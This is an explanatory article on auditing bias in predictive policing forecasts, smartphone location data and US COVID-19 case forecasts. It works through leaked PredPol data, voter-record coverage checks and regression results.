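The survey recorded where victims lived, and the simulation treated this as where the crimes happened. Simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so the study does not test feedback. The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén, which lost hot spots, is one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, while Kennedy, which gained them, is working and lower class.

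More recent simulations show how much the results depend on what is assumed about actual crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood. It therefore leaves out the differences in reporting that caused the disparities in Bogotá, and it warns that the direction of bias might reverse in longer runs. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) models Bolivia and tracks crime separately from reporting, which depends on trust in institutions. In that model, a reform that increases trust can raise recorded crime even when the number of victims stays the same. A forecast trained on those records would then predict more crime in the places where the reform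 had increased trust.

### Leaked forecasts by race and income

The Markup and Gizmodo examined forecasts the company had produced for its clients. They found millions of them on an unsecured server through a link on the Los Angeles police website. They kept 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US police agencies, covering February 2018 to January 2021, and discarded those from outside the agencies' contract dates.

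The journalists ranked census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, by the number of forecasts they received, according to the accompanying methodology (The Markup, 2021). They compared the 5 percent with the most forecasts and the 5 percent with the fewest to the whole jurisdiction. The table shows, for each group of residents, how many of the 38 jurisdictions had a larger share of that group in those areas than overall.

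| Residents | Areas with the most forecasts | Areas with the fewest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, and households earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in eight. Across all block groups, however, the number of forecasts was only weakly correlated with residents' race and ethnicity. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation was 0.16 for the Black share of the population, 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the White share.

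Block groups are much larger than the forecast boxes, so the journalists also looked at individual blocks in areas whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of 46 majority-White block groups, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents. This suggests the main analysis understated the disparity, although the stable areas were only a small part of the data. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the overall trend. In some of them, many boxes covered car parks and shops in affluent White areas, and the analysis counted these forecasts towards nearby residents.

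This audit compares selection rates, so it shows who lived where the software recommended patrols, but not whether the forecasts were too high there. In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, Singal criticises The Markup and Gizmodo for treating the disparity as evidence of bias. MacDonald likewise said that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup answered with the national figures on unequal reporting, but those differences are small compared with the gaps in the forecasts. At one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, the software issued 2,900 forecasts in 29 months, compared with 154 in a majority-White area about four miles away. A 12 percent difference in reporting could explain a gap that large only if the ranking of boxes greatly magnified it. True differences in crime and heavier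 policing are other possible causes, and the leaked forecasts can't separate these explanations.

MacDonald also called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department had doubled up some shifts by mistake, and that the files for at least 20 others included forecasts made after their contracts had ended. The journalists had already removed the out-of-contract forecasts. They kept the duplicate forecasts because the department had received them.

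PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity. Their 2018 study estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly, but it matched later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt this version, which MacDonald said would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". Unlike selection for medical care, which was plainly a benefit, patrols can both protect residents and expose them to more stops and arrests, so how people view the disparity depends partly on which effect they think is larger.

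The journalists asked for records showing when officers had visited the forecast areas, and only one agency provided more than a few days' worth. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in those areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Without knowing whether officers had gone there, the journalists could not tell if the forecasts had no effect or if police had ignored them.

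### Plainfield's forecasts against later crime reports

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) used patrol records kept by the police department of Plainfield, New Jersey, to test the software's forecasts against later crime reports. Officers had visited the forecast area in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department rarely if ever used the software to direct patrols. After The Markup excluded the 129 cases, deterrence by patrols could not explain why a forecast crime did not appear.

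A forecast counted as correct if the police recorded a crime of the right type, in the right place and during the right shift. The Markup enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were correct, or 0.6 percent. Of about 10,000 burglary forecasts, 0.1 percent were correct.

These rates were bound to be low because the software issued 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, or about one a day. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, only 1.4 percent of the forecasts would have been correct. The share of crimes that the forecasts matched, 34 of 336 or 10 percent, is more informative. The Markup called the software's performance slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not calculate how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have matched,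 or how well officers could have done with a list of the previous year's hot spots.

The 2023 Plainfield audit again checked predictions against reported crime, and the reports did not show whether a member of the public or a patrolling officer had made them. The Markup also did not break down the errors by neighbourhood race or income. Since the 2021 audit had included demographic groups but not outcomes, neither audit could show whether the software over-predicted crime in Black or Latino neighbourhoods.

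### Systems and rules in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company known for gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the source code of Geolitica's forecasting model, so the audits of PredPol are only indirect evidence about the replacement.

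Some newer US systems assess vehicles instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that scans data from automatic licence plate readers, labels vehicles "suspicious" based on their driving patterns, and flags them for officers to stop. The Associated Press revealed the programme in 2025. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) reported in September that the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees Border Patrol, was also supplying bank records for this purpose. Such systems are harder to audit with the methods used for PredPol, because an auditor can't look up a vehicle's demographics in the census, and officers learn whether a suspicion was justified only for the vehicles they stop.

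Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictive policing systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not generally apply to forecasts about places. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, June 2026) reports that police use of AI in the United States is growing faster than the rules for it.

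## Phone location data: who is missing

Phone location data leave out people who have no smartphone, leave it at home or refuse to share their location. Governments and researchers use these data to estimate how many people visit a place or travel between districts, and many COVID-19 models used those estimates as inputs. The most widely used US dataset came from the company SafeGraph. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with voting records and found that the dataset was more likely to miss visits to polling places with many older or non-white voters.

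### No labels and no true counts

SafeGraph's data covered about 47 million devices in the United States. The company obtained locations from weather, navigation and other apps whose users had agreed to location tracking. It counted the devices at each of more than six million shops, parks, churches and other places. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used these counts to study social distancing, and California and several cities used them to set COVID-19 policy.

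An auditor faces two obstacles in finding out whom the data miss. To protect privacy, SafeGraph gave researchers only totals for each place, without visitors' age or race, and it did not disclose which apps supplied the data. Auditors also rarely have an independent count of visitors to a shop or park to compare with the phone data, which people wanted because such counts were scarce.

North Carolina's election records overcome both obstacles because the state records who votes in person on election day and asks for date of birth and race on its registration form. Coston and colleagues took the 2018 general election records from L2, a company that compiles public voter files, and matched voters' precincts to polling places in SafeGraph's data. This gave them the true number of voters at each of 558 locations, along with the voters' age and race, for a total of 539,607 voters.

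The match kept only 20.8 percent of the state's polling places, partly because the auditors dropped schools, where ordinary traffic varies too much from day to day to estimate. The matched voters still closely resembled all election-day voters in age and race. The race data is less reliable than the age data because data companies estimate race when voters leave it blank. A Pew Research study of five such companies found that they had the correct race for 79 percent of people overall and 67 percent of African Americans.

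### Coverage at five polling places

Coverage here means recorded visits divided by true visits. Some people go to a community centre on election day for reasons other than voting, so the auditors first subtracted the average number of devices on the day before and the day after:

coverage = (devices on election day − average on adjacent days) / voters

They defined disparate coverage as a nonzero rank correlation between coverage and a demographic share, such as the share of voters over 65. A rank correlation compares how places rank on two measures. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), and a few extreme places affect it less than an ordinary correlation.

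The table shows five invented polling places. Ranks run from lowest to highest.

| Place | Devices on election day | Average on adjacent days | Voters | Coverage | Voters over 65 | Coverage rank | Age rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0% | 15% | 5 | 1 |
| B | 28 | 4 | 800 | 3.0% | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| C | 47 | 5 | 1,200 | 3.5% | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 14 | 2 | 600 | 2.0% | 30% | 1 | 4 |
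| E | 27 | 2 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 2 | 5 |

When no two places tie, the rank correlation for n places is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a place's two ranks. The differences are 4, 1, 1, −3 and −3, and their squares add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Places with more older voters tend to have lower coverage. But if the order of the five places were random, a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other would turn up 13 percent of the time. The real audit could detect much weaker correlations because it had 558 places.

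### Testing the assumptions

The audit depends on two assumptions. One, which the auditors call "no induced confounding", is that the method of estimating coverage does not itself create the correlation. Suppose younger people vote in busy community centres and older people in quiet fire stations. If the subtraction fails to remove all the visitors who did not come to vote, coverage will look higher where voters are young, even if SafeGraph records every age group equally well.

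To test for this, the auditors repeated the calculation with device counts from 40 other weekdays in October and November 2018, keeping the election-day voters in the formula. Nobody was voting on those days, so any correlation with the voters' age or race had to come from lasting features of the buildings. For both age and race, the election-day correlation was more negative than on any of the 40 other days. The chance of that happening at random is 1 in 41, or about 0.024.

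This test cannot detect a problem that occurs only on election day. If fire stations turn away non-voters that day and community centres do not, the auditors subtract visitors who never came to the fire stations, and coverage there looks too low. They considered this unlikely because most polling places are public buildings, but they could not check it.

The auditors needed the other assumption, "no selection bias", to extend the result from these voters to other people and other days. It would fail if, for example, older people left their phones at home when they went to vote but carried them everywhere else. The auditors argued that this was unlikely. Testing the assumption would have required another dataset.

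### Older and non-white voters

The phone data did detect election activity, with a rank correlation of 0.383 between extra devices and actual turnout, but the counts for individual polling places were very imprecise. Among polling places with 20 extra devices, turnout ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300.

Coverage had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 and −0.11 with the share who were not white. Since polling places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters, each association made the other look weaker. Coston and colleagues therefore put both shares into one regression, and the association with age became about a quarter stronger. Both associations were again unusually negative compared with the 40 other weekdays, although the association with race was at least as extreme on one of those days. Coverage was lowest where voters were both older and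 non-white.

These correlations are weak, and age and race together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in coverage. The gap matters more when someone adds up counts from many places, because systematic errors don't tend to cancel out as random ones do. The auditors showed this by dividing an imaginary supply of masks in proportion to the phone counts and then in proportion to the number of actual voters. They split the polling places at the median share of voters over 65 and at the median non-white share.

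| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The last column is calculated from unrounded shares. Places with older and less white voters would have received over a third too little, at a time when older people and several minority groups faced the highest risk from COVID-19. The auditors also ranked places by traffic, as a city might when choosing sites for mobile testing. Each additional percentage point of voters over 65 was associated with a drop of about five positions relative to the ranking by turnout.

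Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021) reports that the data were over four times more likely to capture traffic to places with younger, mostly white visitors than to places with older, non-white ones. The table implies a ratio of about two. It compares broad halves of the polling places, while the larger figure presumably compares the extremes.

The audit measured places, not individuals. Coverage may be low because older people use smartphones less, or because they live in rural areas with poor reception. Older people are undercounted either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, since giving more weight to older phone users would not recover visits that went unrecorded because of poor reception.

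### Why SafeGraph's own check found no gap

SafeGraph does not recruit set numbers of devices from each area or group, according to its user forum page *A few general questions about core and pattern data*. In 2019 the company checked whether the data were balanced anyway and concluded that they were "well-sampled across demographic categories". It published its code, which Coston and colleagues praised, but its method could not have revealed the gap they found.

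SafeGraph estimated each device's home from where it spent most nights. It then assumed that the devices in each census block group had the same demographic mix as the residents. Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people live in a block group, and Black residents own 30 of the 100 devices recorded there. The method would attribute 50 devices to each group and miss the disparity. It can miss age disparities too. In 2019, 96 percent of US adults under 30 owned a smartphone, compared with 53 percent of those over 65, but within a block group the method treats both as equally likely to be in the data.

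SafeGraph then added up its counts for the whole country, so an excess of older people in one state could hide a shortage in another. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, report the company's results at different scales. Nationally, the correlation between devices and population across racial, educational and income groups was above 0.99. The correlation between the numbers of devices and residents was 0.966 across counties but only 0.176 across block groups. Many COVID-19 studies used the data for single shops or neighbourhoods, where the agreement was poor.

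Li and colleagues applied the same method to the years 2018 to 2022 and found that the typical state or county had errors of less than about 5 percent for most groups. People over 65 were not generally under-represented from 2020 on. These findings don't refute the voter audit, because the method measures only whether devices are spread evenly between areas and assumes they are spread evenly among the people within each area.

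The study is more informative about change over time. The number of devices fell from 13.4 percent of the US population in May 2022 to 4.9 percent in July, possibly because of a disruption at a data supplier. A forecaster who used the raw counts would have seen a large apparent drop in visits. In the median state, Black residents went from 9 percent over-represented in 2018 to 7 percent under-represented in 2022. The voter audit covered a single day in 2018, and repeating it is laborious because polling places change with every election, no national database lists them, and the auditors had to do much of the matching by hand.

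### How far the gap carries into a forecast

A gap in the data does not always produce a biased forecast. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) distinguish between having too few people from a group and having people who are unrepresentative of it. A model that predicts travel from age and district can learn from a few older people if they travel like other older people in their district. If older people with smartphones travel more than older people without them, the model will predict too much travel for older people, and more smartphone data will not correct the error.

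Ravishankar and colleagues analyse unrepresentative data for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the true probability of a yes is p, and biased sampling multiplies the odds of a yes in one group's training data by Δ. A model that learns those data perfectly will predict

Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

If 20 percent of a group truly have the outcome and Δ is 2, the model predicts 33 percent. If Δ is 1.25, it predicts 24 percent.

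Their auditor uses an algorithm called Bias Scan, which searches combinations of attributes, such as women under 25, for the group whose predictions most exceed the actual outcomes. Because it picks the worst of many groups, it gives even a fair model a score above zero. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a score above the following threshold will occur for a fair model at most a share α of the time:

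h = 0.202M + 0.523z√M

Here M is the number of different combinations of attributes in the test data, and z is the standard normal value for the chosen α (1.645 for 5 percent). The threshold does not depend on the number of people tested, but a biased group's score grows with that number, on average by log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ per person in the group.

With 100 combinations of attributes, the threshold is 28.8. For a group with a true rate of 20 percent, the auditor would need test results for about 660 members to detect a Δ of 2, and about 6,900 to detect a Δ of 1.25. A forecast of 24 percent where the true rate is 20 percent could therefore go unnoticed in a group of several thousand people.

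Whether the scan finds biased data also depends on the type of model. In an experiment with records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, the researchers made reoffending by White women look too common in the training data. A random forest, which can learn patterns specific to combinations of attributes, reproduced the bias, and the scan identified the right group almost exactly. A standard logistic regression had no term for White women specifically, so it raised its predictions slightly for all women and all White people. The scan then largely missed the affected group, however strong the bias was. Adding a term for White women solved the problem.

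These results hold only when the test data are free of the bias. For SafeGraph, such data would be true visit counts, which exist for few places besides polling stations. Undercounting visits is also a form of measurement error, and Ravishankar and colleagues leave measurement error to future work, so their thresholds do not directly apply to the gap in SafeGraph's data.

The closest evidence on forecasts of a quantity is a simulation in *Biases in human mobility data impact epidemic modeling* (Schlosser, Sekara and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied records from mobile operators in Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iraq. An operator records a trip only when someone uses their phone in two places, so people who make few calls seem to travel little. The fifth of users who spent the most on calls accounted for about half of all recorded trips, and the fifth who spent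 the least accounted for under 5 percent.

The researchers corrected the data so that each fifth contributed equally, scaled up trips where the operator had few customers, and estimated travel for districts with none. They then simulated an epidemic on the original and the corrected data. With the corrected data, the disease reached districts in Sierra Leone six days earlier on average, and up to 16 days earlier in some. It arrived an average of 2.7 days earlier in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 0.3 days later in Iraq. National epidemic curves changed less, so a check of the national forecast could have missed the problem in remote districts, where the disease often arrived earlier with the corrected data.

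The correction assumes that rich and poor people make equally many trips. Schlosser and colleagues support this assumption with studies from Colombia and France, but they had no record of actual travel in the three countries. The simulation therefore shows that district forecasts are sensitive to who is in the data, but not which forecast was closer to the truth.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later audits have found gaps in other phone datasets, but the missing people differ between datasets. In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared two sources with the 2020 census in Mexico's 2,478 municipalities. Facebook's coverage hardly varied with a municipality's population. Veraset, which combines data from many apps as SafeGraph did, covered large, wealthy and well-connected municipalities better. Neighbouring municipalities also tended to have similar errors,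 especially in the Veraset data, so adding up counts across a region would not cancel the errors out. Researchers commonly check only that phone counts are roughly proportional to population over large areas, and Cabrera and colleagues conclude that this is not enough.

Phone location data can also under-represent wealthier people. In call records from Santiago, Chile, the highest income group made up 14.4 percent of users but 31.1 percent of the census population, according to *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression* (2026). This group also travelled over the widest area, so a simple average of the records understates how far the city's residents travel.

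den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, looked at how much data each person produces, using phones in ten US cities. In New York, a fifth of users produced about 60 percent of the data points. Residents of poorer areas and areas with more Black residents produced less data in all ten cities, but the size of the difference varied widely. Areas with many university graduates produced up to 7 percent less data than the median area in New York and up to 25 percent more in San Antonio. When the researchers trained a model of these patterns on nine cities and tested it on the tenth, it did considerably worse for half of them, so a correction developed in one city may not work in another.

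Location data from a representative set of users can still be biased, because apps record some activities, such as driving with navigation, more often than others. *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) proposes using surveys of how people spend their day as an outside reference to correct this bias.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, audited predictions instead of inputs. Their model, trained on data from 4.9 million phone users in Texas, listed 20 places that each user might visit in the following week. They counted a prediction as correct if the user went to at least one of them. They had no data on users' race, so they assumed that the users in each home area had the same racial makeup as its population and that the model was equally accurate for every group there.

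| Group | Accuracy using ZIP code areas | Accuracy using counties |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

The gap between White and Black users shrank from 5.5 to 3.2 percentage points when the auditors switched from ZIP code areas to counties, although the predictions were the same. Neither analysis captures differences within a ZIP code area, so the true gap could be larger than 5.5 points.

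Kumar and colleagues also tested collecting more data from groups with low prediction accuracy as a remedy. This cut the total disparity by up to 40 percent, mainly when the training set was still small. But the groups were clusters of users with similar movements, sized to match the state's racial make-up, so the benefit for actual racial groups is uncertain. The researchers scored all predictions against visits that phones had recorded. Texans who did not share their location were missing from both the training data and the audit.

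## The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: errors by race and by rural or urban county

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths from research teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used them in its public communications. About half of the Hub's models used data on people's movements, in some cases the SafeGraph data that under-represented older and non-white voters. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models*, scored 36 of the Hub's models against reported cases in 3,067 counties and found larger errors in counties with more Hispanic residents and in less urban counties. The sizes of these gaps are easy to misread, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty.

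### The Hub and the CDC's case forecasts

The CDC and a research laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Hub in April 2020, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (2022). Teams submitted forecasts in a common format so that users could compare them or combine forecasts from several models into one, called an "ensemble".

The Hub started with forecasts of deaths and added cases in July 2020. Infections usually show up in case reports before death reports, so case forecasts can give earlier warning. The CDC first posted ensemble forecasts of cases on August 6, 2020, as Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Their group included CDC staff and many of the forecasters.

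The case forecasts often failed when they were most needed. A 95 percent prediction range should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's ranges for states and territories contained the outcome less than half the time, even one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the range for most places at every lead time.

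These checks measured how reliable the forecasts were overall. Abrar and colleagues examined which places had the largest errors. They used weekly county forecasts of cases, one to four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to October 2022. They chose cases because the data on hospital admissions and deaths covered only states and larger areas. The CDC had stopped publishing the forecasts before the last ten months of the study period.

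### Scoring a range with pinball loss

Each forecast in the audit consisted of seven quantiles: 2.5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 97.5 percent. For a quantile τ (0.9 for the 90 percent quantile), a forecast f and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

τ(y − f) if y is at or above f

(1 − τ)(f − y) if y is below f

Suppose a forecaster puts the 90 percent quantile at 100 cases. The loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 if 120 cases occur, but 0.1 × 20 = 2 if 80 occur. The outcome should exceed this quantile only one time in ten, so the score penalises an outcome above it nine times as heavily as one the same distance below.

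Under this weighting, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90 percent quantile they actually believe. Raising the quantile by one case lowers the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is above it and raises the penalty by 0.1 if the outcome is below it. The expected decrease and increase are equal when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the quantile as above it, which is the definition of the 90 percent quantile.

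The formula printed in the article has a sign error. For outcomes above the forecast it gives τ(f − y), which would make the loss negative. The analysis presumably used the correct version, because Abrar and colleagues describe the losses as strictly positive and take their square roots.

For each forecast, they averaged the loss over the seven quantiles and divided the average by the county's population. The table shows the calculation for an invented county of 100,000 people, with 150 cases in one scenario and 50 in the other.

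| Quantile | Forecast | Loss if 150 cases occur | Loss if 50 cases occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 60 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 25% | 80 | 17.50 | 22.50 |
| 50% | 100 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 75% | 120 | 22.50 | 17.50 |
| 90% | 140 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 97.5% | 160 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Average | | 12.3 | 12.3 |

Dividing 12.3 by 100,000 gives a loss of 0.000123 per resident, which is close to the typical values in the audit.

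The two averages are equal because the seven quantiles are symmetrical around the median. Each quantile penalises over- and under-prediction differently, but the differences cancel out when the forecast is evenly spread. The audit therefore measures the size of the errors, not whether forecasts for a group of counties were too high or too low. Abrar and colleagues warn that larger errors could lead to an unfair distribution of hospital beds. An auditor would also need the signed errors to know which counties would have received too few.

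### Why county populations stood in for race

A direct audit would compare forecast and actual cases among Hispanic residents, Black residents and so on. That was impossible because the Hub's forecasts covered whole counties, and many counties had not collected complete data on the race of people who tested positive. Abrar and colleagues instead tested whether errors were larger in counties where a group made up more of the population. Their main model has the form

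log(expected √loss) = α + β₁·Hispanic + β₂·Black + β₃·Asian + controls

where the three variables are the groups' shares of the county's population and White residents are the reference group. The square root reduces the influence of very large losses. For the same reason, the auditors removed the largest 1 percent of losses. This makes the estimates more stable, but if the worst failures were concentrated in certain kinds of county, it also hides part of the disparity.

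The controls were the share of residents over 65, the prevalence of certain illnesses, the state, the phase of the pandemic, the lead time, the type of forecasting model and whether it used mobility data. The auditors began with nine illnesses, including diabetes and heart disease. Several were so closely correlated with other variables that the regression could not separate their effects, and only asthma, obesity and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) remained in the race model.

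The regression controls for state, so it compares counties mainly with others in the same state. Forecasts that were equally poor throughout a state with many Hispanic residents would therefore contribute little to the Hispanic coefficient.

In a separate regression, the auditors replaced the racial shares with three levels of urbanisation. They grouped the CDC's six categories into large metropolitan counties, small and medium metropolitan counties, and a least urban group. The last group combines "micropolitan" counties, which contain a small city or large town, with "non-core" counties, which have no town of that size.

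No regression includes both race and urbanisation, so the results for each may partly reflect the other. Asian Americans live disproportionately in metropolitan areas, where errors were lower. Some of the accuracy associated with Asian residents may therefore be an effect of large cities.

### What a coefficient of 1.216 means

The article reports each coefficient as exp(β), the factor by which the expected square root of the loss is multiplied when a variable rises by one unit. This factor was 1.216 for the Hispanic share, 0.976 for the Black share and 0.515 for the Asian share. Compared with large metropolitan counties, it was 1.065 for the least urban counties and 1.027 for small and medium metropolitan counties.

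Abrar and colleagues write that errors rose by about 21.6 percent for every 1 percent increase in a county's Hispanic population. If "1 percent" means one percentage point, this cannot be right, because the effects multiply to give larger differences between otherwise similar counties than any real forecasts show. A ten-point increase in the Hispanic share would multiply the modelled error by 1.216¹⁰, or about seven. A ten-point increase in the Asian share would multiply it by 0.515¹⁰, reducing it to about 0.1 percent of its former value.

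The numbers make sense if the shares run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. One unit is then the difference between a county with no Hispanic residents and one where everyone is Hispanic, and a ten-percentage-point increase in the Hispanic share multiplies the modelled error by 1.216^0.1, an increase of about 2 percent. This coding is an inference from the arithmetic, since it does not appear in the article's main text.

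An earlier version of the study supports it. In *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) regressed the loss itself on the racial shares. They reported that a 1 percent increase in the Asian population was associated with a 0.0006 lower loss. The typical loss was about 0.0002, so a one-percentage-point increase would have made it negative, which is impossible.

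The preprint also compared groups of counties and found that the median loss was about 29 percent higher in majority-Hispanic counties than in majority-White ones. If the Hispanic share is measured from 0 to 1, the published coefficient implies a similar difference, with a loss about 26 percent higher in a county with 70 percent Hispanic residents than in a similar county with 10 percent. If the share is measured in percentage points, even the square root of the loss would be more than 100,000 times as large in the first county as in the second.

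The table converts the published coefficients using the 0-to-1 coding. The last column squares the change to undo the square root, which gives an approximate change in the loss.

| Comparison | Published coefficient | Change in square root of loss | Approximate change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share 10 points higher | 1.216 | +2.0% | +4.0% |
| Black share 10 points higher | 0.976 | −0.2% | −0.5% |
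| Asian share 10 points higher | 0.515 | −6.4% | −12.4% |
| Least urban vs large metropolitan | 1.065 | +6.5% | +13.4% |
| Small or medium vs large metropolitan | 1.027 | +2.7% | +5.5% |

Moving from a large metropolitan county to one of the least urban has a larger effect on errors than a ten-point rise in the Hispanic share, even though the headline figure for urbanisation is smaller than the one for Hispanic residents. The urbanisation figure compares two kinds of county that actually exist. The Asian coefficient is the hardest to interpret. The median county was 0.7 percent Asian and none had an Asian majority, so the figure of "48.5 percent lower" errors describes a county far outside the data.

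### Lead time, model type and mobility data

The auditors reran the regressions, allowing the gaps to vary with the features of the forecast. The percentages in the following tables refer to the square root of the loss. The race percentages compare a county made up entirely of the named group with an otherwise similar all-White county, again assuming the 0-to-1 coding. The urbanisation percentages compare the least urban counties with large metropolitan ones.

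| Lead time | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Least urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | +29.8% | −6.3% | −77.2% | +13.3% |
| 14 days | +24.6% | −3.1% | −62.3% | +9.1% |
| 21 days | +18.5% | −1.3% | −38.7% | +4.9% |
| 28 days | +16.8% | 0.0% | −20.1% | +2.0% |

All the gaps shrink as forecasts extend further ahead, but the modelled error in the main regression was 30 percent higher at 28 days than at 7. Abrar and colleagues suggest that forecasting four weeks ahead is so difficult everywhere that differences in data quality matter less. An auditor who checked only the ratio of errors between groups would prefer the less accurate long-range forecasts.

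The next table compares model types. Compartmental models divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how people move between them. The baseline model's median forecast is the latest week's case count.

| Model type | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Least urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +28.1% | +2.1% | −24.3% | +4.9% |
| Compartmental | +23.5% | +0.9% | −53.7% | +6.6% |
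| Statistical | +21.3% | −4.1% | −56.8% | +9.7% |
| Deep learning | +19.3% | −9.0% | −28.3% | +4.4% |
| Ensemble | +18.3% | −5.0% | −42.9% | +5.3% |

The ensemble row is the most relevant to the public because the CDC posted ensemble forecasts. It has the smallest Hispanic gap, but it also includes ensembles that individual teams built.

In their published article, Abrar and colleagues conclude that deep learning and ensemble models gave the most balanced results. In their preprint, however, deep learning models were the least fair, with the largest gaps between Hispanic and other counties. The preprint compared differences in average loss, while the published article compares ratios and controls for more variables. A type of model with large errors everywhere can have a wide absolute gap and a modest ratio, which may explain part of the reversal. Given the reversal and the fact that there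 were only four deep learning models, this evidence is too weak for a health department to use in choosing a type of model.

Models that used mobility data had smaller racial gaps than those that did not.

| Mobility data | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Least urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | +31.2% | +6.8% | −64.9% | +8.8% |
| Used | +18.5% | −5.1% | −42.9% | +5.8% |

This is surprising because phone data tend to miss some of the same groups. Abrar and colleagues suggest that the data contain useful information about behaviour. But the teams that used mobility data also differed in other ways, and nobody ran the same models with and without it. According to the list of models in Abrar and colleagues' preprint, all four deep learning models used mobility data, so the effects of deep learning and mobility data are difficult to separate. The list also classifies five versions of a Columbia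 University model as using mobility data, though their data came from the census. The comparison therefore does not show that adding phone data to a forecast makes it fairer. On average, the modelled error was only 0.4 percent lower for models that used mobility data.

### Gaps that changed with the pandemic

The auditors divided the study period into seven phases, using the peaks and valleys in national case numbers.

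| Phase | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Least urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +101.8% | +113.0% | −86.3% | +11.6% |
| 1 | +36.6% | −6.7% | −71.3% | +11.3% |
| 2 | +10.8% | −16.3% | +20.1% | −4.2% |
| 3 | +15.6% | +15.2% | −88.9% | +12.4% |
| 4 | −8.2% | −42.5% | −13.6% | +2.1% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −20.1% | +387.1% | −8.5% |
| 6 | +12.0% | +12.7% | −55.3% | +12.0% |

Averaged over the whole period, forecast errors were slightly lower where more Black people lived, but in phase 0, which began in July 2020, they were much higher there. The phase 0 errors matter more than the average for judging possible harm, because that was when the CDC started posting case forecasts and people had few other guides to what would happen next. The gap often reversed in later phases, but those include months when the CDC no longer published the forecasts.

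Abrar and colleagues offer several explanations for the large early gaps, including unequal access to testing, inconsistent reporting and a shortage of past data to learn from. They did not test these explanations separately.

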